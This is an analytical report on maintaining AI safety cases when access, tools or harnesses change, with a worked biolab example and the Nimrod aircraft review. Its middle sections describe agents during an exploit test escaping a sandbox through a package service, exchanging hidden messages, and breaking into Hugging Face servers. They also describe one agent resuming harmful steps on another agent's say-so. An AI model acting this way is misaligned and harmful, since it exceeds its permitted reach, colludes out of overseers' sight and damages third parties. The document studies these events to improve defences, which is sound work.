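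Success on a long task is very sensitive to the reliability of each step. Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all succeed. If the model completes each step 80% of the time, it will complete the whole attack about 11% of the time. If better memory raises the rate for each step to 95%, the whole attack will succeed about 60% of the time. Automatic retries also raise the chance of success. An attack that works in 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts, provided that the failures do not alert anyone.

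Harnesses also matter when a safety case compares two models. The Next Web reports that many people, including its own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra's comparable score was 62.7%. That mistake made the newer model look better, but a similar mistake in a marginal-risk argument could hide a danger. A developer that tested its new model in a basic harness and a rival's open model in a good one might wrongly conclude that releasing the new model would add no risk.

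ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code. Astra wrote its own tools for each game, including programs to read the board, search for routes and predict the movement of guards. ARC Prize cautions that these results describe the model and its tools together. Permission to run code is therefore much broader than it looks in a safety case's list of tools, because the model can use it to make tools that are not on the list.

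### From puzzles to hacking

Outside testers could not get a complete working attack from Claude Fable 5.1 alone, but they succeeded in one of four sessions with help from a second model. A safety case based only on the first result would have understated what an attacker with access to both models could do.

OpenAI's ExploitGym tests measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. To find the limit of its models' abilities, OpenAI let them reason for far longer than its products allow. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents working separately found a way to exchange messages, and that sharing discoveries made them much more capable than one agent might be alone. A single isolated agent's score would not have reflected that gain.

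Agents were also more likely to probe the limits of their environment and join the unauthorised exchange the longer OpenAI let them work. More computing power therefore changed what the agents tried to do as well as what they could do. An evaluator who tested only short runs could have underestimated both.

Scaffolding can also make a model safer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure. In that test, the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products could cut the rate of such attacks more than a hundredfold, compared with the plain instructions that researchers normally used. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary in its technical report. Even a reduction of that size may not be enough at scale. If a model attempted such an attack in half of all runs, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about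 50 attempts in every 10,000 runs. The result also applies only to that harness, so a customer who builds a different agent on the same model cannot rely on it.

### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the ExploitGym test. An internal research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. OpenAI had switched off the production classifiers to measure the models' full ability, which left the sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, as the main protection for everyone else.

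OpenAI assumed that the agents could not reach the internet or one another. They had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal service for installing software packages, and that service could reach the internet. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet themselves, and they also used it to leave messages for other agents. "The agents have no direct internet access" remained true, but it was nearly worthless as a safety claim because it did not cover indirect access.

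Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for answers to the test ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were about 22% of the test's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A threat model built around malicious users would not have covered this route to harm, because no user asked the agents to do it.

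The warnings began two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in a training run tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the agents' messages, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's report describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

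On 5 July, OpenAI took the package service offline after the agents' activity crashed it. It removed the shared password that agents had been using, blocked the flaws it knew about, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. OpenAI had good evidence that it had closed one way out, but a safety case would have needed evidence that there were no others. The leaders handling the outage also did not realise that agents had been communicating, even though staff had found the messages a week earlier.

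Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an alert about unusual account activity, and linked the activity to the intrusion the next day. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, locked away the research model's weights and removed the package service from that environment. It now requires risky code to run inside virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. It also monitors the written reasoning and actions of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the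 activity.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the models it covers. In August many projects were still waiting to move to safer environments. A safety case that relies on this monitoring should state what it covers and how quickly it triggers a response, because a company under pressure to save money could easily reduce the coverage or let responses slow.

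OpenAI later replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors' ability to find that kind of behaviour, so the replay does not show how well they would detect a new kind.

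OpenAI is not the only organisation with this problem, as the AISI test mentioned earlier shows.

### Assumptions about long runs and training

The behaviour that a developer expects from a model can also be a boundary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. The company had relied on its usual tests before deployment. During use, the model failed in new ways that those tests had not captured, partly because a persistent model has more opportunities to take an unwanted action.

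OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, gave users more control, and then restored limited access. The sequence matters because an agent can divide one harmful act into several steps that look harmless separately. For example, an agent's job often includes reading private files and posting to websites, but posting after reading a private file may leak it.

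Longer runs carry more risk even if the model's behaviour stays the same from hour to hour. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of acting outside its task in any hour. If a company leaves 100 such agents running for a day, the chance of at least one incident is about 91%. OpenAI's finding about longer runs suggests that the hourly chance may rise as the work continues, which would make an incident even more likely.

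In September, a network settings error let an OpenAI model reach the live internet during training. The company had assumed that its rebuilt environment prevented this. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog commentary by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model queried a public chatbot. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, the alert that exposed the agents came eleven days after they regained internet access.

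OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. In November, it wrote that frontier training should have no live internet access, given the current state of alignment research and security. It now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape the training environment or contact agents they should be isolated from.

In the September incident, the claim that the model could not reach the internet was false again, despite two months of expensive work to make it true. But the claim that staff would notice an escape quickly was correct. A safety case for a capable agent should contain both claims, with separate evidence for each, and explain why a single fault could not disable both the boundary and the monitoring. Neither protection worked in July, when OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on the tests.

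### OpenAI's safety case for training runs

On 29 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which sets out what a developer should establish before and during a large reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring.

Before a training run, people and AI agents would check the tasks for faults. An impossible task can teach a model to look for ways around the rules, and a badly designed score can reward it for finding them. Developers would also track how well the model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which this ability would block further progress. Automated graders would not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide what monitors look for.

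For containment, the developer would use partly trained versions of frontier models to attack the sandbox and the infrastructure around it, after analysing whether this was safe. The attacks should cover every service the model could touch during training, such as a store of saved web pages. This requirement closely fits the July incident, because the agents could reach the package service even though it was outside the sandbox. Live monitoring would alert a person and automatically pause the run, and the developer would store the agents' records in a form nobody can alter.

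The commentary by thezvi adds organisational steps. Staff would write down how the plan might fail, and the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist would all have to approve the run. The developer would also need to be able to pause the run and return to an earlier version of the model. These requirements are substantial, but OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star".

Neither account mentions a rule that reopens the safety case when the environment changes. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply when OpenAI gave a finished model new tools. The company's November rules require a review when a model moves to a new stage of access. Connecting a new service to a sandbox mid-run would not count as such a move.

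OpenAI's findings are a good argument for adding such a rule. OpenAI warns in its technical report on the July incident that proving a security claim once is not enough, because gaps can come from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks. After the incident, it restarted projects one at a time, each under its own restrictions. A written rule could make this normal practice. Any new service, permission or network route would reopen the containment claim, and the run would wait until the red team had attacked the new arrangement. If OpenAI had followed that rule on 5 July, it could not have resumed the tests two days later after repairing only the known flaws.

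The blog commentary argues that an attempted breach should count as an incident even if it fails, and that OpenAI's guidelines leave this out. Such attempts would also be a useful trigger for reopening the safety case. The failed attempt on 8 May came 64 days before agents stole production credentials from Hugging Face. By investigating failed attempts instead of waiting for a successful escape, a developer may learn that its assumptions about the model are wrong while the boundary still holds. This would produce more false alarms, so the review could begin with a quick check of whether the agent was trying to get around a restriction.

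The commentary also expresses doubt that completing the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. This is a fair objection to any list of precautions, because the developer still has to argue that the precautions together keep the risk acceptably low, and a model may find a route that nobody listed.

### Which tool additions matter

Most new tools are harmless. Four questions can separate the important additions from the rest:

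- **Does the tool allow a new kind of action?** Reading, writing, running code, spending money and contacting people are different kinds. A new kind may create a route to harm that the threat model lacks.
- **Does it extend what the model can reach?** The answer should include whatever the tool itself can reach. OpenAI's package service would have passed a check of what it was for and failed a check of what it was connected to.
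- **Will the model work longer without anyone looking?** Longer runs give it more chances to go wrong and may exceed anything the evaluators tested.
- **Does a person approve fewer of its actions?** If the safety case assumed that somebody would read each answer before acting on it, automatic execution removes a safeguard.

Approval must also come from someone entitled to give it. During the July incident, one agent stopped because it concluded in its written reasoning that the next step would be unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it continued. A safety case that relies on approval should therefore explain why messages from other agents, or text on a web page, cannot pass for approval.

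The table applies the four questions to a chat model that previously had no tools.

| Question | Read-only search tool | Shell with network access |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of action | Only reading, if tests confirm the restriction | Running, installing, changing and deleting software |
| New reach | Public information, and live websites if the tool opens them directly | Anything the machine can reach, including through other services |
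| Longer unattended work | Slightly longer, while the model reads results | Potentially hours or days |
| Less human approval | Not for actions, since a person still decides what to do with the answer | Yes, unless somebody approves the commands |

A search tool is a milder addition than a shell, a program that carries out typed commands on a computer, but it still affects the safety case. Search can supply knowledge that the model lacks, so evaluators who tested the model without it need to repeat the capability tests with it. This matters most if the developer removed dangerous material from the training data. If the evaluators already gave the model a better search tool than the product will have, their results should carry over.

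The developer also has to verify that "read-only" access really is read-only. In May, agents in an OpenAI research environment with web access through a controlled service used login details they found online to create a repository on Hugging Face. A tool that searches a stored copy of the web is easier to defend than one that contacts live sites, but a stored page can still contain an attacker's instructions, which the model may follow. If the same model can see a customer's private files, its search queries could also reveal some of that information to the search provider. The developer may therefore need a new argument for the combination, even if the search tool is safe enough by itself.

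A shell with network access changes the answer to all four questions. The inability argument needs new tests because the model can now write its own tools, try them and correct its mistakes. The threat model needs to include harm that starts with the model's own actions, such as attacking outside companies without a user's request. The safeguards template relies on the claim that the model cannot cause large-scale harm autonomously, and that claim is unsupported until evaluators have tested the model with the shell connected.

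Human approval is difficult to keep in this setting. If an agent runs 600 commands in a working day and a person spends 20 seconds on each, checking them takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. Most people would start approving commands without reading them. OpenAI offers a partial alternative: another model reviews commands that need special permissions, then blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run that OpenAI tested. The safety case would then need evidence of how often the reviewing model misses dangerous actions, particularly when an agent has spent hours looking for a way to get past it.

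A developer can reduce the problem by restricting the tool. A shell inside a disposable virtual machine, with no network and a ten-minute limit, still lets the model run code, but the model can access much less and has little time to act unsupervised. The developer must still show that the model has no indirect way out of the machine. Adding a network connection later would be a separate change, even if the product's feature list still shows only "shell".

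## Deciding how much of the case to redo and what to do meanwhile

Most changes in access don't justify rewriting a whole safety case. If new features always led to months of testing, product teams would soon stop telling the safety team about them. But a hasty approval can leave a false claim in place for a year. The developer therefore needs a procedure for deciding how much to redo and a safe way to run the product in the meantime.

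### From trigger to decision

The reviewer starts by describing the change in terms of access, since a product name such as "Research Mode" is little help. The description covers what people can do now and what they will be able to do afterwards on each of the seven dimensions. It also lists other changes due in the next few months, because the case has to hold for the product that results from all of them.

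The reviewer then marks every claim that the change affects, tracing it through the argument as Kelly and McDermid recommend, and works out which evidence still applies. Evidence from more permissive access carries over to stricter access, but not the reverse. There are then three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | When it is enough | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A note in the existing case | Existing evidence still supports every marked claim | The developer makes its identity checks stricter |
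| A partial re-test | Some claims need new evidence, but their wording can stay | The developer replaces its output classifier with a cheaper one |
| A new case | A claim near the top is false, or there is a new pathway to harm | The developer publishes the weights, or connects a chat model to a shell |

If the developer switches to a cheaper classifier, it can still claim that users rarely get harmful answers, as long as it repeats the tests behind that claim. But testing cannot support the claim that its safeguards stay in place once it publishes the weights.

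Partial re-tests take much less work if the developer originally tested its safeguards separately. Clymer and colleagues measure the delay from account bans in a separate exercise, which the developer needs to run only once for a given set of identity checks. A developer that replaces a classifier can repeat the main red-team exercise and reuse its figure for how long a banned attacker takes to get a new account. It still has to update the number of bans, because a weaker classifier will flag fewer people.

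A note takes the least work, so a busy team will be tempted to choose it. The developer can counter this by requiring a written reason for each marked claim and a second person's agreement. If the second person disagrees, a short re-test is usually quicker than debating the claim.

During the review, the developer needs interim limits. If it controls the change, the simplest option is to delay it. If the change has already happened, for example because someone has published a jailbreak, the developer should fall back to a form of access that its evidence covers. It might switch off a tool, restore an older filter or lower the daily message limit. The limit has to match the problem, since closing registration will not stop an attacker who already has an account. The limit should stay in place until somebody approves changing it, so that it does not lapse because people forget about it.

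Finally, the developer should record the decision, including the marked claims, the evidence it reused and why, the interim limits, and the names of the people who approved them. The record should also include any disagreements, because they show where to look first if the case later fails. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and decision-makers such as the board receive it. They note that the same body sometimes reviews the case and makes the decision. That may be acceptable for a small change, but the person who wants the launch should not do either.

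### How long a correction can take

Some changes happen before anyone can review them, so the developer also needs to know how quickly it must react. The imaginary developer in Clymer and colleagues' template tests its assistant before launch and does not deploy it if the estimated risk is above the limit. It keeps testing the safeguards after launch. If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the limit, the developer corrects the deployment within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

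Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, a placeholder for however long a developer cautiously expects to need. To check whether a month would be fast enough, they simulated a sudden collapse of the safeguards. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and then a universal jailbreak appears, which works on every request. From then on, the assistant is as helpful to attackers as the pre-mitigation version, and people partway through an attempt keep their progress. With the example inputs, risk crossed the limit three months after the jailbreak appeared, so correcting the problem within a month would have been soon enough.

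The delay arises because an attempt takes a long time. We can see this with the invented numbers from the uplift example, in which 20 people a year each spend 180 days on an attack and the limit is 0.1 additional successes a year. An attacker needs three days to do one effective day of work with all safeguards in place, but only one day after a collapse. For simplicity, we count a success on the last day of an attempt.

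| Days since the collapse | Effective days in an attempt that ends then | Chance of success | Uplift per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.3% | 0.04 |
| 30 | 80 | 0.57% | 0.09 |
| 34 | 83 | 0.6% | 0.10 |
| 90 | 120 | 1.1% | 0.20 |
| 180 | 180 | 1.9% | 0.36 |

This developer would have about 34 days, so a fix that took a month would barely be in time. Repairing the safeguards would not reduce the risk immediately, because attackers would keep the answers they already had. If the developer fixed the problem on day 30, uplift would stay at about 0.09 for another five months, until the attempts that had benefited from the whole gap ended.

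The simulation and the policy also measure time from different starting points. The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, while the one-month period begins when the developer identifies the problem. The condition that has to hold is:

time to notice + time to decide + time to correct < time until risk crosses the limit

If deciding and correcting together take a month, a developer with three months has two months to notice the jailbreak. The developer in our example would have less than four days.

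Clymer and colleagues word the one-month promise in two ways. In their outline, the month starts when the developer sees risk "increasing towards the threshold", but in the finished case it starts when the developer identifies risk above the threshold. Under the finished case's wording, a developer could exceed the threshold for a month without breaking its promise. The outline's version is safer and fits the rest of the argument better, since the developer is supposed to keep the risk that is forecast a month ahead below the threshold.

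The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack or when they start, but a widely publicised jailbreak might well attract more attackers. The published pseudo-code also appears to count an attacker's earlier progress twice after the jailbreak. That would make the simulated risk too high, which is the cautious direction, but a developer should fix it before using the code to choose a deadline.

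### Fast harms and public weights

A one-month correction works only against slow misuse of a hosted model. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. If an attack took three days, one person could make ten attempts in that time. Agents can be faster than people. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the three-day intrusion at Hugging Face until a week after the intrusion ended.

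For fast harms, the developer needs either safeguards that stop an attack while it is happening, such as a monitor that pauses the agent automatically, or access limits so strict that the risk would be acceptable even if the filters failed completely. A promise to repair the filters later adds little to a safety argument based on either approach.

Once a model's weights are public, only testing done before launch still protects anyone from downloaded copies. When a developer estimates the risk of publishing the weights, it should therefore not count on later corrections to reduce that risk.

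### Revision and emergency protocols

The inability template by Goemans and colleagues deals with the same problem for new kinds of cyberattack. Its argument rests on three pieces of evidence: adequate monitoring (E2.1), a protocol for revising the safety case (E2.2), and a protocol for responding to major risks that emerge quickly (E2.3). Goemans and colleagues suggest extending the monitoring beyond the developer's own logs by working with government authorities and joining Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, where organisations exchange warnings about threats.

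A revision can take weeks because the aim is to get the argument right. The emergency protocol should require much less proof, because staff may have to use it before anyone knows whether the argument is wrong. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for critical alerts, for example, staff should pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false.

Two defeaters could undermine this part of the argument. Harm may occur before monitoring detects it (D2.1), and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product (D2.2). The template doesn't resolve either problem, but Goemans and colleagues say a full safety case should specify how the developer will deal with them.

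The incentive problem affects individual employees as well as companies. An engineer who takes a popular product offline at night causes a certain and visible loss, while leaving it running will probably do no harm. Even when alerts are serious enough to justify a shutdown, most may be false. If 5% of them are real, 19 out of 20 shutdowns will look like mistakes the next day. A company that criticises its staff for those 19 should not expect them to shut the product down when the alert is real.

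One remedy is to let the engineer on call switch the system off without permission, but require a senior manager's approval to switch it back on. Preparing smaller steps also helps. Disabling one tool for an hour is much less disruptive than withdrawing a model, so people will be more willing to do it on weak evidence. The developer's contracts should allow such interruptions, so that the threat of a customer's lawsuit doesn't become another reason to wait.

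### Drills, staged rollouts and outside reviewers

Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response before launch. This would fill a gap in their own template, where the only evidence that the developer will correct a problem within a month is its policy of doing so. In a drill, the red team might start using a working jailbreak on a Friday evening without warning anyone. If the company took 6 days to notice it, 3 to decide what to do and 24 to repair the filter, the total would be 33 days, one day less than the limit in our example. A sensible developer would want a larger margin.

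A staged rollout limits the number of people who can exploit a mistake, but finding no misuse in the first stage is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose 1,000 customers use a new feature and monitoring finds no misuse. Even if the monitoring is perfect and the customers are typical, the rate of misuse could still be about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would be 3,000 people among a million customers. The length of the stage also matters, because a two-week trial can show how often jailbreaks work but not whether somebody could complete a six-month attack.

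Outside reviewers are useful because they do not need the launch to succeed. But the external review of DeepMind's scheming argument took about four person-months, so one person starting fresh could not finish similar work within the one-month period. A developer can bring reviewers in before launch, when they have time to learn the whole argument, and later ask them to check only the claims a change affects. Buhl and colleagues warn that developers and regulators still need to build the capacity to review safety cases effectively.

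### A worked example with two changes at once

In a hypothetical example, a company hosts an assistant with dangerous biological capabilities. Vetted laboratories complain that its classifiers block legitimate research, so one product team plans to exempt them. Another team plans to give the same laboratories a tool that runs code on an isolated machine without network access. Such customers are plausible, since Clymer and colleagues mention university virologists as people who could benefit from access to dangerous capabilities after identity checks.

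The two teams ask for separate reviews. The reviewer of the exemption notes that the laboratories use a chat product, so a person has to read each answer and act on it. Experts judge that nobody can use more than three harmful answers a day. The reviewer of the code tool notes that the classifiers let an attacker get only about one harmful answer a day before a ban. Each reviewer relies on a limit that the other team is about to remove, and approves the change.

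The number of useful answers per day is the smaller of the number the safeguards let through and the number the attacker can use. An agent with the code tool can use 30 a day, and the service allows 200 messages a day.

| Access | Answers let through | Answers an attacker can use | Useful answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Exemption only | 200 | 3 | 3 |
| Code tool only | 1 | 30 | 1 |
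| Both changes | 200 | 30 | 30 |

By itself, the exemption adds two useful answers a day and the code tool adds none. With both changes, the total is 30 a day, whereas adding their separate effects to the original rate would give only three. Goemans and colleagues warn of a similar problem in capability tests, where interactions between skills can make combined scores misleading. They also point out that several risks may be acceptable separately but unacceptable in total.

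A joint review begins with a single statement that vetted laboratories will be able to get unfiltered biology answers and have the model use them in code, up to 200 messages a day. This makes it clear that the users, filters and tools all differ from those of the public product. Monitoring may differ too, because a monitor trained on conversations might not detect dangerous material in code or data files.

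The reviewers then mark the affected claims. The existing case covers novices rather than professionals like these customers. Its red team tested the model without the exemption or the tool, and its uplift calculation assumes that attackers gain nothing from additional answers. The claim about autonomous harm needs new evidence because the model can now run code. The evidence on bans still partly applies, since a laboratory's account is hard to replace, but it does not cover an attacker who steals one.

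Little of the other evidence carries over. The company tested the pre-mitigation model without the code tool, and tested the tool with the classifiers on. The reviewers therefore ask for a new case for the vetted laboratories, based mainly on vetting and monitoring. The public product needs only a note and an automatic check that public accounts cannot obtain the exemption.

In the meantime, five laboratories get the exemption only in the chat product, where the separate review supports it. They can use the code tool in another workspace, where the classifiers stay on. Someone could still copy an unfiltered answer from the chat into that workspace. The classifiers should catch it, but the red team tests this before the trial begins.

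The red team, which now includes biologists, then spends eight weeks testing the exemption and tool together. It finds that an attacker could use 12 harmful answers a day, fewer than the feared 30 but more than the 5 the new case allows. The company limits the combined service to four code runs a day, with at most one harmful answer used in each, and the red team confirms that the limit works. The limit will frustrate some laboratories, so staff can check a specific project and approve more runs for it.

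The head of product requested the change, and the safeguards team wrote the new case. A reviewer from outside both teams checked it, and the company's chief risk officer approved it. Their record includes an objection from one biologist, who wanted a limit of two runs. The approval expires after six months or when the programme reaches 50 laboratories, whichever comes first. A drill has shown that the company can switch off the combined service within an hour.

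Testing every combination would quickly become impractical, because ten optional features allow 1,024 of them. The developer needs to test only the combinations that people will be able to use, including temporary ones, such as a combination that exists for three weeks between two launches.

### How reviews miss a change

A mistake can go unnoticed in a long series of notes even if reviewers take care over each one. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time when deciding that a note is enough has about a 54% chance of getting 12 independent decisions right. Somebody should therefore check the whole case against the live product from time to time, without relying on the earlier notes.

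Partners can change access without the developer knowing. A software company might build a hospital assistant on a hosted model, then give it memory and let it work overnight. The developer would see only more requests arriving through the same API. The contract can require 30 days' notice of such changes, but the developer should also look for signs of them in the traffic, because the partner's engineers may never have read the contract.

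Teams reuse evidence outside its original setting. A product manager may hear that the model "passed red-teaming" and cite this as evidence for the safety of a coding agent, although the red team tested a chat product. Teams should label each result with the model version, filters, tools and type of access that the testers had.

The loss of a British military aircraft is a documented example of changes combining into a hazard that a safety case missed. On 2 September 2006, the reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official investigation and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

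Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the Haddon-Cave Review's summary, which traces the aircraft's design flaws to about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The first was a cross-feed duct, which, according to the engineering society SPE, carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could restart engines in flight. Engineers added a conditioning pack that used hot air from the same system in about 1979, and permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that Haddon-Cave agreed with the military Board of Inquiry that the hot duct ignited the fire. The Board had also found that the RAF did not identify the full implications of successive changes to the fuel system when it formally adopted air-to-air refuelling.

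The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the safety case between 2001 and 2005, more than ten years after the last of these modifications, so the modifications did not make an existing case out of date. Preparing it should have revealed the combined hazard, and the Review called it the best opportunity to do so. But the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to Parallel Project Training.

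One of the unresolved hazards caused the fatal accident, as Haddon-Cave recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The pipes could reach 400 degrees, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic fire suppression. Officials signed off the safety case anyway, during a PowerPoint presentation. An AI company could make the same mistake if its review lists "effect of the code tool with the exemption" as an open question and it launches anyway. While a question about a serious harm remains open, an interim limit should stay in place.

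The case failed even though it had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. The case lacked the knowledge of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write it and that few people there knew it existed. For an AI model, the equivalent people include the engineers who run the filters, the staff who read account flags and the customers who build agents. They are likely to know about an undocumented exemption or a monitor that regularly fails.

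The Ministry was also under pressure to save money. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, Haddon-Cave describes a 1998 report that warned of shrinking resources and growing demands on the Nimrod fleet. Officials dismissed it as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The Ministry's logistics organisation then had to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and the Ministry removed a level of senior oversight above the Nimrod team. The team's leader told the Review that he sometimes felt "abandoned".

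Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended calling them "Risk Cases", writing them in-house and giving front-line staff a major role. In its manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, the Military Aviation Authority now uses the Nimrod case to teach common mistakes. The manual also includes a checklist for describing the context in which an aircraft operates.
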